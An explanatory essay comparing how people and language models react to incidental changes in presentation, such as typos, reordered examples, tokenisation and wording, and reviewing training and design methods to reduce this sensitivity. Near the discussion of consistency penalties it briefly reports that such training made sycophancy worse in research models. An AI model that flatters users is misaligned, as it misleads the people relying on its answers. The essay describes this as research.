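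These are anecdotes from a company that offers AI judging, and it gives no figure for the size of the bias. It averages 20 judgements of each script, which cancels out errors that differ from teacher to teacher but cannot remove a preference for neat writing that most teachers share. The AI transcribes each script before judging it, so neatness can affect its judgement only if the transcription contains mistakes.

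Experts also disagree when the presentation is identical. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe noise audits, in which an organisation gives several employees the same cases and compares their judgements. In an audit at an insurance company, two underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average, as when one quotes 800 and the other 1,400. Executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

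That measures disagreement between people. A human equivalent of the rerun baseline requires one person to judge the same case twice. In a 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Kahneman and three co-authors describe software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. Researchers could easily mistake inconsistency that large for an effect of wording.

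### What people read through

People cope well with many purely visual changes to text. They read unfamiliar fonts every day, and for years websites kept out automated programs by asking visitors to type distorted letters that only people could read.

Misspellings mostly slow people down. A reader who has to stop at "invocies" will still add up the right invoices. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues, people read about 11% more slowly when the inner letters of words were out of order, and about 36% more slowly when the first letters were.

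Some changes of wording have no visible effect. CBS News and *The New York Times* have tested different versions of candidates' names in their polls, such as "Hillary Clinton" and "Hillary Rodham Clinton", and Frankovic reports that the choice made no difference.

### Reordered examples and altered alphabets

The studies above tested only people. A smaller group of studies has put people and language models through the same changes. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, used puzzles in which words stand beside strings of letters:

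- square: C C C
- rectangle: c c c
- circle: C C
- oval: ?

A square is to a rectangle as a circle is to an oval, so the expected answer is "c c". The researchers then reordered the first three rows, which kept the same information but separated the related words. They tested students at Brown University and several models. The best-performing models were GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 405B (both 2024).

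Shuffling the rows made no apparent difference to people but lowered the scores of all three models. In the original order, a model's odds of giving the expected answer were about half of a person's, a gap that chance could explain. After the shuffle, they were between a tenth and a fifth of a person's. For example, if people gave the expected answer 80% of the time in both orders, the models would give it about 65% to 68% of the time before the shuffle and 28% to 43% after it.

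Only 18 people saw the original order and 17 others saw the shuffled one, and each attempted four puzzles. At a success rate of about 80%, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of at least 13 points. A modest drop among people could therefore have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the models' probably would not have.

Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow: A P", lowered the scores of people and all three models by about 25 points. But replacing the related words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", lowered people's scores by about 15 points, Claude 3 Opus's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60, even though the solver could ignore the words and complete the pattern of letters. When the researchers removed the words altogether, Claude 3 Opus still gave the expected answer about 80% of the time and GPT-4 about 90%, so both could complete the pattern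 when there were no words to mislead them.

Misleading words affected people too. When only the last word was unrelated, as in "square, rectangle, circle, lime", people did about 50 points worse than with no words. Claude 3 Opus also lost about 50 points, and GPT-4 lost about 80. Musker and colleagues conclude that people ignore the words when none are related but still rely on them when most are.

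A longer-running dispute concerns letter puzzles. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat typical human scores on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles in which "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by testing versions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the shuffled alphabet begins m, t, b, r, k, and "m t b" becomes "m t r", then "t b r" should become "t b k". People's scores held up on the altered puzzles, but the GPT models' scores dropped substantially.

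Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also test whether the solver can count positions in an unfamiliar sequence. They showed that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. This suggests that counting caused much of the difficulty, though people can count along a row of letters without a program.

The dispute matters less than it seems for comparing sensitivity to presentation. A new alphabet changes which letter comes next, so it changes the task, as new numbers do in a word problem. Shuffling rows is a better test because it doesn't change the expected answer.

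### Survey questions and moral dilemmas

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 (both in use in 2023), on changes known to shift people's survey answers, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid" or reordering the options. They reported in a 2024 paper that the models generally did not react as people do. Even a model that shifted in the same direction as people also changed its answers in response to typos and other changes that have little effect on people's answers. A model can therefore be more sensitive to presentation than people are without being sensitive in the same way.

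In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave a late-2022 version of GPT-3.5 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies with large numbers of people. They ran each experiment about 1,000 times. In one survey, the model's answers identified it as a political conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, its answers identified it as a liberal in 99.3% of runs.

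Some changes had smaller effects. In one experiment, participants read a passage that called them and others either "consumers" or "individuals", then said how much they trusted others to save water. The effect size (the difference between the two average answers divided by how much answers typically vary) was 0.12 in people and 0.11 in GPT-3.5, although the model's result could have been chance.

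Moral dilemmas provide more direct evidence that chatbots can be more sensitive to wording than people are. A 2025 *PNAS* paper by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared people with chatbots from 2024 on dilemmas worded in opposite ways. Most of the chatbots, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no" whichever course of action the question proposed. Such a chatbot might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so its advice would depend on which question the user asked.

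The most recent comparison is less conclusive. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared 843 Americans with eight small open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, that answered as people of various political parties and housing situations. The survey asked how much they supported an affordable-housing project 2 miles from home and one an eighth of a mile away. The Americans supported the nearby project less, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among owners than among renters on a four-point scale.

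Half of the respondents answered about the nearby project first. This order had no detectable effect on the gap between owners and renters in the human sample, but it shifted the gap in four of the eight models by 0.10 to 0.37 points. Qwen 2.5 14B had the average gap closest to the human one, but its gap was about 0.06 points in one order and about 0.43 in the other. This shift of 0.367 points is larger than its average gap.

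Cai and colleagues point out that they did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive than people. The human data are compatible with a shift of up to about 0.2 points, so people could have shifted as much as two of the four models, which had shifts of 0.10 and 0.163. The models' effects were also easier to detect because their answers varied less. Within groups that shared a party and housing situation, the variance of Qwen's answers was typically about a tenth of the variance among people.

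### Why the two are hard to compare

Most studies of people give each person only one version of a problem. Someone who has just answered the disease problem worded in terms of lives saved may recognise it when it is reworded in terms of deaths, and answer consistently for that reason. A model that starts a new session has no memory of the earlier one, so researchers can give it both versions and count how often its answers change.

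When researchers show each wording to a separate group of people, they learn only how the average answer changes. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option with one wording and 22% with the other. If the wording moved people only towards the gamble, 50% would answer the two versions differently. If some people moved the other way, the share would be higher. It could be as high as 94%, with 72% switching from the certain option to the gamble and 22% switching from the gamble to the certain option. A 5-point change in a survey is therefore not comparable to a model changing its answer to 5% of questions.

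A model's runs are also a poor substitute for a group of people. Suppose a new wording gives everyone the same small push towards "yes". In a varied group, only people who were already close to "yes" will change their answer, perhaps 4 in 100. All runs of one model start from nearly the same position, so the push will change either almost all of them or almost none. This may explain GPT-3.5's switch from conservative to liberal. If so, the model was very consistent between runs, and a small push may have been enough to reverse its answer.

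Researchers can measure people's sensitivity to presentation by asking many respondents one question, but measuring a model's takes many questions, and running the model more often does not remove that need. If the model's leanings varied as much across questions as people's do on one question, the same push would reverse about 4% of its answers.

Researchers sometimes use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers as a substitute for the spread of answers in a population. Kang tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. The model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of 18 question pairs, so its probabilities revealed little about how an order effect might vary. Some results also depended on which label stood for which answer.

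A lack of variation distorts effect sizes too. In another Many Labs 2 experiment, people and GPT-3.5 both rated a gift that was expensive for its kind, such as a $45 scarf, as more generous than a pricier gift that was cheap for its kind, such as a $55 coat. The effect size was 0.78 in people and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. The same difference in ratings would produce both effect sizes if the model's ratings varied only a twelfth as much as people's. In six of the 14 experiments, the model's answers varied so little that Park and colleagues could not analyse them.

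Estimates of how much presentation sways people are also uncertain. The original study of the word "consumers" reported an effect size of 0.87, about seven times the 0.12 in Many Labs 2. An earlier experiment suggested that asking people about their relationships before asking about their lives as a whole changes how closely the two answers agree, but this effect nearly disappeared in Many Labs 2. A model that showed no such effect would have seemed less sensitive than people when compared with the earlier experiment, but about as sensitive when compared with Many Labs 2.

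People and models also receive the task in different forms. Landy and Goldstone's students saw symbols at measured distances on a screen, whereas a model that reads typed text receives a sequence of tokens in which a space is just another character. None of the studies that directly compare people and models repeated the equation experiment with a model, so they don't show whether misleading spacing would affect a model's order of operations.

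### People and models by type of change

The newest model in these direct comparisons dates from early 2025, and several are from 2022 or 2023. Stronger systems may do better, especially on the puzzles and word problems, where changes in presentation already tend to hurt stronger models less. Among the models tested, whether AI systems are swayed more than people depends on the type of change.

| Change | People | Models | More affected |
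|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading spacing in a formula | Often apply the operations in the wrong order | No matching test | Unknown |
| Misspelt words | Read more slowly but usually understand | Accuracy drops when the damage is heavy, and typos can change survey answers | Models, probably |
| Handwriting | May mark neat work higher | May misread the text | Not comparable, since the mistakes differ |
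| Order of examples in a puzzle | No apparent change | Large drop in three models of 2023 and 2024 | Models |
| One irrelevant example | Drop of about 25 points | Drop of about 25 points | Neither |
| Opposite wordings of a moral question | No general tilt towards "no" | Most chatbots of 2024 tilt towards "no" | Models |
| Order of survey questions | Large effects in some surveys, none detected in the housing survey | Clear effects in four of eight small models | Unsettled |

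## Why do learned systems respond to features that do not matter?

Nothing in a language model's design makes it treat two wordings of the same question alike. It can only learn to do so from training, which often rewards relying on the wording.

### From text to the next token

A model chooses each token of its answer to "What is 15% of the total of these three invoices?" in four steps:

1. A tokeniser, a program that runs before the model, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary.
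2. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values called a vector.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of each later one.
4. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes the probabilities from which the system picks the next token.

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by frequency. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. Two prompts that look almost the same to a person can therefore be split into different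 tokens before the model processes them.

The later steps do not remove the difference. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts have zero probability of giving the last token exactly the same final vector if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values.

Nikolaou and colleagues study how the distance between two prompts' final vectors depends on the model's weights. Because the model consists of smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the vectors differ, then show that ordinary training cannot move the weights into the small set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they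 found no two prompts with matching vectors. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from the vectors to the probabilities the model computes from them.

The theorem shows that the design preserves every difference in wording, which leaves training to determine which differences affect the answer. It doesn't show that models are sensitive to paraphrase, because two different vectors can be very close together and both may lead to the answer "150". A smaller caveat is that the proof treats weights as exact numbers, whereas computers round them.

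### Common text is easier

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token of text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this should make models more accurate on common tasks and word sequences, even when frequency has nothing to do with the right answer. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, even though the decoding rule was the same.

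Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, explains the difference. The most probable output is the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output), which is how well the output fits the input multiplied by how common the output is. If a model decoded perfectly, only one message would fit, and its frequency would not matter. A model that decodes imperfectly has several candidates, so their frequency affects which is most probable. Suppose the coded letters fit "dogs" four times as well as "they", but "they" is ten times as common at that point in a sentence. "They" is then the more probable output, by 10 to 4.

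Models also do worse on rare tasks. Given a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, which is much rarer online than a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but almost entirely wrong.

These effects explain only part of the sensitivity to paraphrase. Rewording a question changes the input but not how common the right answer is, and McCoy and colleagues found that the input's probability mattered less than the output's. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences in rot-13 was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. There is also some evidence from ordinary prompts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Gonen and colleagues that models did worse on prompts they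 assigned a lower probability.

Training a model to reason reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks became harder. The model was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is rarer. Accuracy alone would not have shown that this version was harder for it. Newer reasoning models may do better on all these tasks.

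### How a typo changes the tokens

Spelling affects a model through the tokeniser. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". The model receives two pieces that usually mean something else and has to recover the word from context.

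Larger models handle typos better. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", using only definitions that each model had already answered correctly. One typo in an important word reduced accuracy to 86% for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 and to 95% for the largest.

To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenisers. When English questions contained typos and similar noise, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy, depending on the tokeniser. With decorative characters, such as letters in circles, 13 of the models lost more than half of their accuracy. The other model lost only 11% because its tokeniser first converts such characters to plain letters. These losses are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose questions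 that nearly all the models had answered correctly, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

A typo changes both the text and its tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the tokens, for example by giving a model "cat" as "c" and "at". Across 20 tests, three models kept 93%, 88% and 73% of their performance on text split into tokens at random. Unfamiliar tokens alone therefore lower performance somewhat, but the best of these models recovered most of the meaning.

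How the tokeniser splits text matters more for numbers. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do with commas, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The text of the sums was identical, and only the grouping, which users can't see, had changed.

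Models acquired this tolerance of odd tokens when developers trained them to follow instructions. Before that, they often replied with nonsense such as "haviin gauests". Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models treated the odd tokens as misspellings and imitated them. Copying misspellings makes sense for a system trained only to continue text in the same style, but not for one trained to answer messages.

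### Features that happened to predict the answer

Training can also reward a model for using a spurious feature, meaning one that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate complaints from other messages, using equal numbers of each. Most of the complaints came through a web form that puts a blank line at the top, while most other messages came by email without one. A classifier that checked only for the blank line would label 95% of the training messages correctly.

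The wording provides a second clue. In 80% of messages it is clear and points to the right label 98% of the time. In the other 20% it is vague and right only 75% of the time. If the two clues are independent, the best strategy on the training data is to multiply their odds. The odds of being right are 19 to 1 (95 to 5) for the blank line, 49 to 1 for clear wording and 3 to 1 for vague wording. When the clues conflict, the classifier should therefore follow the blank line only if the wording is vague.

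Later, customers start using the form and email equally for every kind of message, so the blank line no longer predicts which kind a message is. The table gives the share of messages that the classifier labels correctly.

| Messages | In training, using the blank line | In training, ignoring it | Later, still using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (80%) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Vague (20%) | 95% | 75% | 50% |
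| All | 97.4% | 93.4% | 88.4% |

Using the blank line raised accuracy by four points on the training data, and a test on similar messages would not have revealed a problem. Once the blank line no longer predicts the label, using it lowers accuracy by five points. Adding or removing a blank line changes the label of every vague message but no clear ones. GPT-4.1's marks followed a similar pattern in the study by Faghih and colleagues, changing more often on questions it had not initially answered correctly.

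Language models can learn to rely on sentence patterns that do not matter to the task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on facts written in a different sentence pattern for each subject area. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in another subject's pattern. When the researchers kept the pattern and replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

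The experiment made the pattern unusually useful. Every sentence showed only that two things were associated, so for a person's name, the pattern may have been the best clue to whether the answer should be a country or an occupation. If so, relying on it was partly sensible. The evidence from models without this extra training is mixed. On a test of sentiment in tweets, OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 85% to 48% when a pattern from another task replaced a familiar instruction. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases.

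### Reading from left to right

In the models behind most chatbots, attention works in one direction, so the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain. A person who reads a question before a passage can reconsider the question in light of the passage. A model given the same order can use the question's vectors when processing the passage, but it cannot revise them.

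*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) finds that models do worse on multiple-choice questions about a passage when the answer options come before it. The proposed explanation is that the options' vectors then contain nothing from the passage, whereas with the passage first, each option's vector can already reflect how well the option fits. Poor memory does not seem to be the cause, because models could recall the options at least as well when they came first. The researchers tested their explanation by blocking attention from the options to the passage, and by copying in option vectors that the model had computed after seeing the passage.

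When the options come first, tokens after the passage can still draw on both the options and the passage, but the model has less opportunity to combine them. This could be one reason why shuffling rows lowered the models' scores in Musker and colleagues' word puzzles, although they did not test this.

### What changes inside the model

Haller and colleagues examined how a change in presentation affects a model's internal vectors. They gave ten open models true and false statements and trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two using the last token's vector. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 50%. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 96%.

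The scores fell when Haller and colleagues added typos or stray punctuation, or changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They fell further as the text became less probable for the model. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so the drop shows that the vectors themselves separated true from false less clearly, not just that old probes failed on new text. The scores also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test.

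Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge relies on superficial resemblance to their training text, but two of their results complicate this. Translating the statements into French or Spanish lowered the scores sharply without making the text less probable, and topics with more familiar wording were not always more robust. The effect of size also depended on the method. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worst when probes read its vectors, but when the researchers asked the Llama models whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. A steep fall in a probe's score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's answers are fragile.

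In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how words work together to produce an answer. They hid different combinations of words and recorded a score for how strongly the model favoured the right answer. For two words, the interaction is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If "green" alone scores 0.1, "hand" alone 0.2, both 2.0 and neither 0, the interaction is 1.7. The words score higher together because "green hand" means a beginner.

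The researchers then made small changes to the text around the question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of these interactions changed substantially.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues identified four factors that go with lower sensitivity:

- extra training on instructions and replies
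- more parameters
- a dense design, in which every part of the model processes every token, instead of a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of many parts
- worked examples in the prompt, of which the first usually helps most

The result for mixtures of experts held even among models that used similar numbers of parameters per token. The researchers suggest that a small change in the prompt can send a token to different experts. The benefit of instruction training agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found for odd tokens.

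All four factors mainly steadied interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words remained the least stable, but this may be partly because of how they are calculated. An interaction among eight words combines 256 scores, so small independent fluctuations in the scores would add up to one 16 times as large. Hiding words also produces text unlike anything a user would send. Still, models with steadier interactions tended to give more consistent answers, so the measure captures something that affects users.

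### Does the model know the answer?

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another may have stored the fact but retrieve it only when the wording provides the right cue. This would explain why any-wording accuracy exceeds all-wordings accuracy, and it fits the findings of Haller and colleagues. A model's weights do not change with the prompt, so they can contain a fact even when a particular wording produces a vector that does not reflect it.

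Lucky guesses can produce the same gap, even on tests that aren't multiple-choice. Suppose a model hasn't learned the year of an event and picks at random from 20 plausible years for each wording of the question. Over nine wordings, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

Several correct answers are better evidence of knowledge than one, because a model guessing in this way would be right in three or more of the nine wordings less than 1% of the time. They are not proof, because guesses may not be independent across wordings. For example, a model that names Paris whenever a question mentions France will be right in every wording if the answer happens to be Paris.

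The gap can also widen because of chance, marking errors, paraphrases that change the question, and switches between answering and declining. Researchers can check for chance using a rerun baseline, which compares nine answers to one wording with one answer to each of nine wordings. If the right answer appears about as often in both sets, the model's uncertainty can explain the gap. If the model answers correctly on almost every run with some wordings and almost never with others, it probably has the knowledge, and the wording determines whether it can use it.

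## Can learned systems be made indifferent to incidental variation?

If ordinary training rewards a model for relying on wording, different training might teach it not to. Engineers can also reduce sensitivity to wording without changing the model, for example by rewriting each prompt before it reaches the model or by combining the model's answers to several versions of the prompt. Some of these methods almost completely remove one narrow kind of sensitivity, but none makes a model indifferent to paraphrase in general.

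### Training on varied presentations

The simplest method is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples with their answers unchanged. If a model is trained on the invoice question with the amounts in many different orders, and the answer is always 150, relying on the order doesn't help it answer correctly.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, tried this on arithmetic puzzles that a program had generated. Each puzzle gives some quantities and the rules for calculating others, with one statement per line. The puzzle is easiest when the statements follow the order of the calculation. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, either on ordered puzzles alone or with extra copies that had shuffled lines and irrelevant statements. These are its scores on new puzzles, in per cent:

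| Order of the statements | Trained on ordered puzzles | Trained with altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the calculation | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| Random | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Reversed | 37.8 | 80.8 |

The altered copies removed the effect of order because they varied the questions. Extra worked solutions to the ordered puzzles varied only the answers, so the effect remained, and the score on reversed puzzles fell to 32.9%.

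These puzzles suit the method unusually well because each line states a separate fact, so a program can shuffle the lines without changing the task. Reordering ordinary text can change its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a reordered story about popcorn mentions "the past 30 seconds" before describing the last stage of cooking. DeepSeek-V3 understandably took the phrase to mean an earlier stage and got 215 instead of 210. Yao and colleagues left paraphrase for future research because it is complex.

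Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, included paraphrases and set a harder test. They trained four open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Each dataset had several templates. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the expected answer.

When trained with one template per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 on its worst test template. Training with many templates raised that score to as much as 0.363, but across the methods in the study, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several kinds of training on many templates lowered the score on the worst template.

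The remaining gap probably overstates how often the models' answers changed in substance. Some templates expect different answer words from others, so a model can lose marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong words. Comparing the best and worst of several scores also exaggerates the difference, because each score is partly due to chance.

The grouping of training examples also matters, because a model learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. When Sadrieh and Štefánik put every template of a question into the same batch, the gap between templates narrowed, but mainly because the best template did worse. Using one template per batch gave the most reliable gains on the worst template. They found that different templates pulled 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions, and they argue that these pulls cancel out within a mixed batch. That probably isn't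 the whole explanation, because opposite pulls in successive batches would largely cancel out too. A batch that includes every template of a question may also contain fewer different questions.

Training on varied formats helped even less in *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Its main measure was the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. After the models received a small amount of extra training on examples in many formats, accuracy rose considerably, but the spread shrank significantly in only one model and grew in another. When the training examples came from an unrelated dataset, accuracy fell below its level without extra training.

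### Penalising disagreement

Augmentation never compares a model's answers with each other. It only rewards each answer for being right. Consistency training adds a direct penalty for answering equivalent prompts differently:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(f(x), f(T(x)))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The task loss measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and D measures how much its outputs for the prompt x and the altered prompt T(x) disagree. λ sets how heavily this disagreement counts toward the total loss.

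Suppose the model chooses between "150" and "135" for two wordings of the invoice question. Let the task loss be the sum of −ln p over the two wordings, where p is the probability the model gives "150". Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they match.

| Probability of "150" in each wording | Task loss | D | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 100 |
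|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 6.94 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 10% | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

D is zero in the last row even though the model is almost certainly wrong both times. Only the task loss penalizes this. If λ is as high as 100, the model that is usually wrong on both wordings gets a better total than the one that is usually right on both but less sure on one.

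Pres and colleagues want developers to use objectives of this form much more widely. In their version, a judge, which can be a language model, scores each pair of replies 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Scoring does not require the right answer, and they argue that checking two replies against each other is easier than writing a good one. They acknowledge the danger in the table's last row, that a model could learn to give cautious, empty replies that never contradict each other, and recommend combining the penalty with training that rewards helpfulness. They cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such faults. If a model's usual answer is flattering, penalizing departures from it can reinforce the flattery.

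Controlled comparisons have so far found little benefit from adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs to training on varied prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik added a Jensen–Shannon penalty to training on many templates. On new examples of familiar tasks, it brought the two Llama models' outputs for different templates closer together than any other method did. However, training on many templates had already cut disagreement on these tasks to between a half and a fifth of its single-template level, leaving the penalty little to correct. On unfamiliar tasks the advantage disappeared, and the smaller Llama became the least consistent of all the versions trained on many templates. Seleznyov and colleagues found that a similar penalty gave lower accuracy and a larger spread across formats than training on varied formats alone.

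Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested contrastive training, which tries to make a model's internal vectors similar for prompts with the same meaning and different for prompts that merely look alike. It worked when they measured the vectors at the answer, which is also where the training compared them. There, pairs with the same meaning were more similar than look-alike pairs by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, the difference was at most 0.03 for the Qwen models, and the Llama models did worse than with simple augmentation. Because the model can see the answer during training, it may learn to group prompts by their answers instead of their meaning, which would not help with users' prompts, since those come without answers.

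Neither study rules out better versions of these methods. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method of each kind, did not tune the penalty strength for every model, and worked mostly with short answers. Larger models might also learn more general consistency.

### Building a symmetry into the system

A system can also be designed so that a particular change in its input cannot affect its output, whatever its weights are. Suppose a network turns each invoice into a number, adds the numbers and computes its answer from the total. The order of the invoices cannot affect the answer, because it does not affect the total.

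The same idea works for any finite group of changes. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of changes in which each can be undone and any two in a row amount to another change in the set. The six ways of ordering three invoices form one. Let f(g(x)) be a model's numerical output, such as the probability of "150", when the change g has been made to x. The average over the group

F(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of f(g(x)) over every g in G

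is exactly invariant. If someone reorders the invoices first, the sum runs over the same six orders in a different sequence and has the same total.

Averaging over a large group takes a lot of computation, so designers often build the symmetry into the network's layers instead. A convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's responses move with it, a property called equivariance. Averaging the responses over all positions then gives an output that barely depends on where the cat is.

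Paraphrase has no such simple group. Nobody can list every rewording of a request, and whether a change is harmless depends on the sentence. Swapping the two names preserves the meaning of "Is Nicole related to Heather?" but not of "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" Small shifts in meaning also accumulate. If each rewording has a 2% chance of changing what the question asks, a chain of 20 leaves it intact only about 67% of the time. A designer could easily make a language model ignore word order, but that would be a mistake, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words and mean different things.

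Pres and colleagues note that built-in symmetries have often brought limited gains compared with making models larger, and that general-purpose designs have replaced many of them. But engineers can still impose a symmetry from outside the model when the list of possible variations is short. For example, the options in a four-option multiple-choice question have 24 possible orders. A program can run the model on all 24, match each letter to its option and average each option's probabilities. Apart from rounding, the result will not depend on the original order of the options, but each question requires 24 runs.

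### Translating the task into a standard form

Canonicalisation converts each input to a standard form before the system reasons about it. If C is the conversion, T is a change in presentation, and C(T(x)) = C(x), the reasoning step receives the same input for x and T(x), so a deterministic program will return the same answer.

Software can easily remove some of this variation, for example by replacing a row of spaces with a single space or decorative letters with plain ones. Converting decorative letters protected one of the models in the tokeniser experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues.

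Differences in wording need a translator that understands the request. A language model could turn any of the five messages about the invoices into a line of code:

0.15 * (240 + 310 + 450)

An ordinary program then works out the result. Whether the message was polite, misspelt or in capitals makes no difference, because none of that remains in the code. Even different translations can give the same value, as they would if another wording led to 0.15 * 240 + 0.15 * 310 + 0.15 * 450.

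The remaining risk is that the translator, itself a learned system, will make a mistake. If it misses the third invoice in one of the messages, the program will calculate 15% of 550 and nothing will indicate the error. A translator that is right for 97% of wordings gives the user the wrong program for the other 3%, however reliable the arithmetic. In the study by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, writing programs instead of reasoning in words reduced but did not eliminate the models' losses on altered school problems. Those problems had new numbers as well as a new presentation, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests that code removes part of the difficulty and leaves the rest in the translation.

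Proof languages such as Lean provide a stronger check on the reasoning. The translator writes a mathematical claim in the formal language, and a small program checks every step of the proof. This guarantees that the formal claim is true, but not that it is the claim the user had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 7 equals 0. If the translator declares a variable as a natural number when the user meant an integer, the result may be a different theorem, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it.

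People can at least inspect a formal translation. A user can read "15% of (240 + 310 + 450)" and see whether an invoice is missing, but nobody can inspect a model's internal vectors that way. Engineers can also have the model translate several wordings of the same task and stop if the programs give different results.

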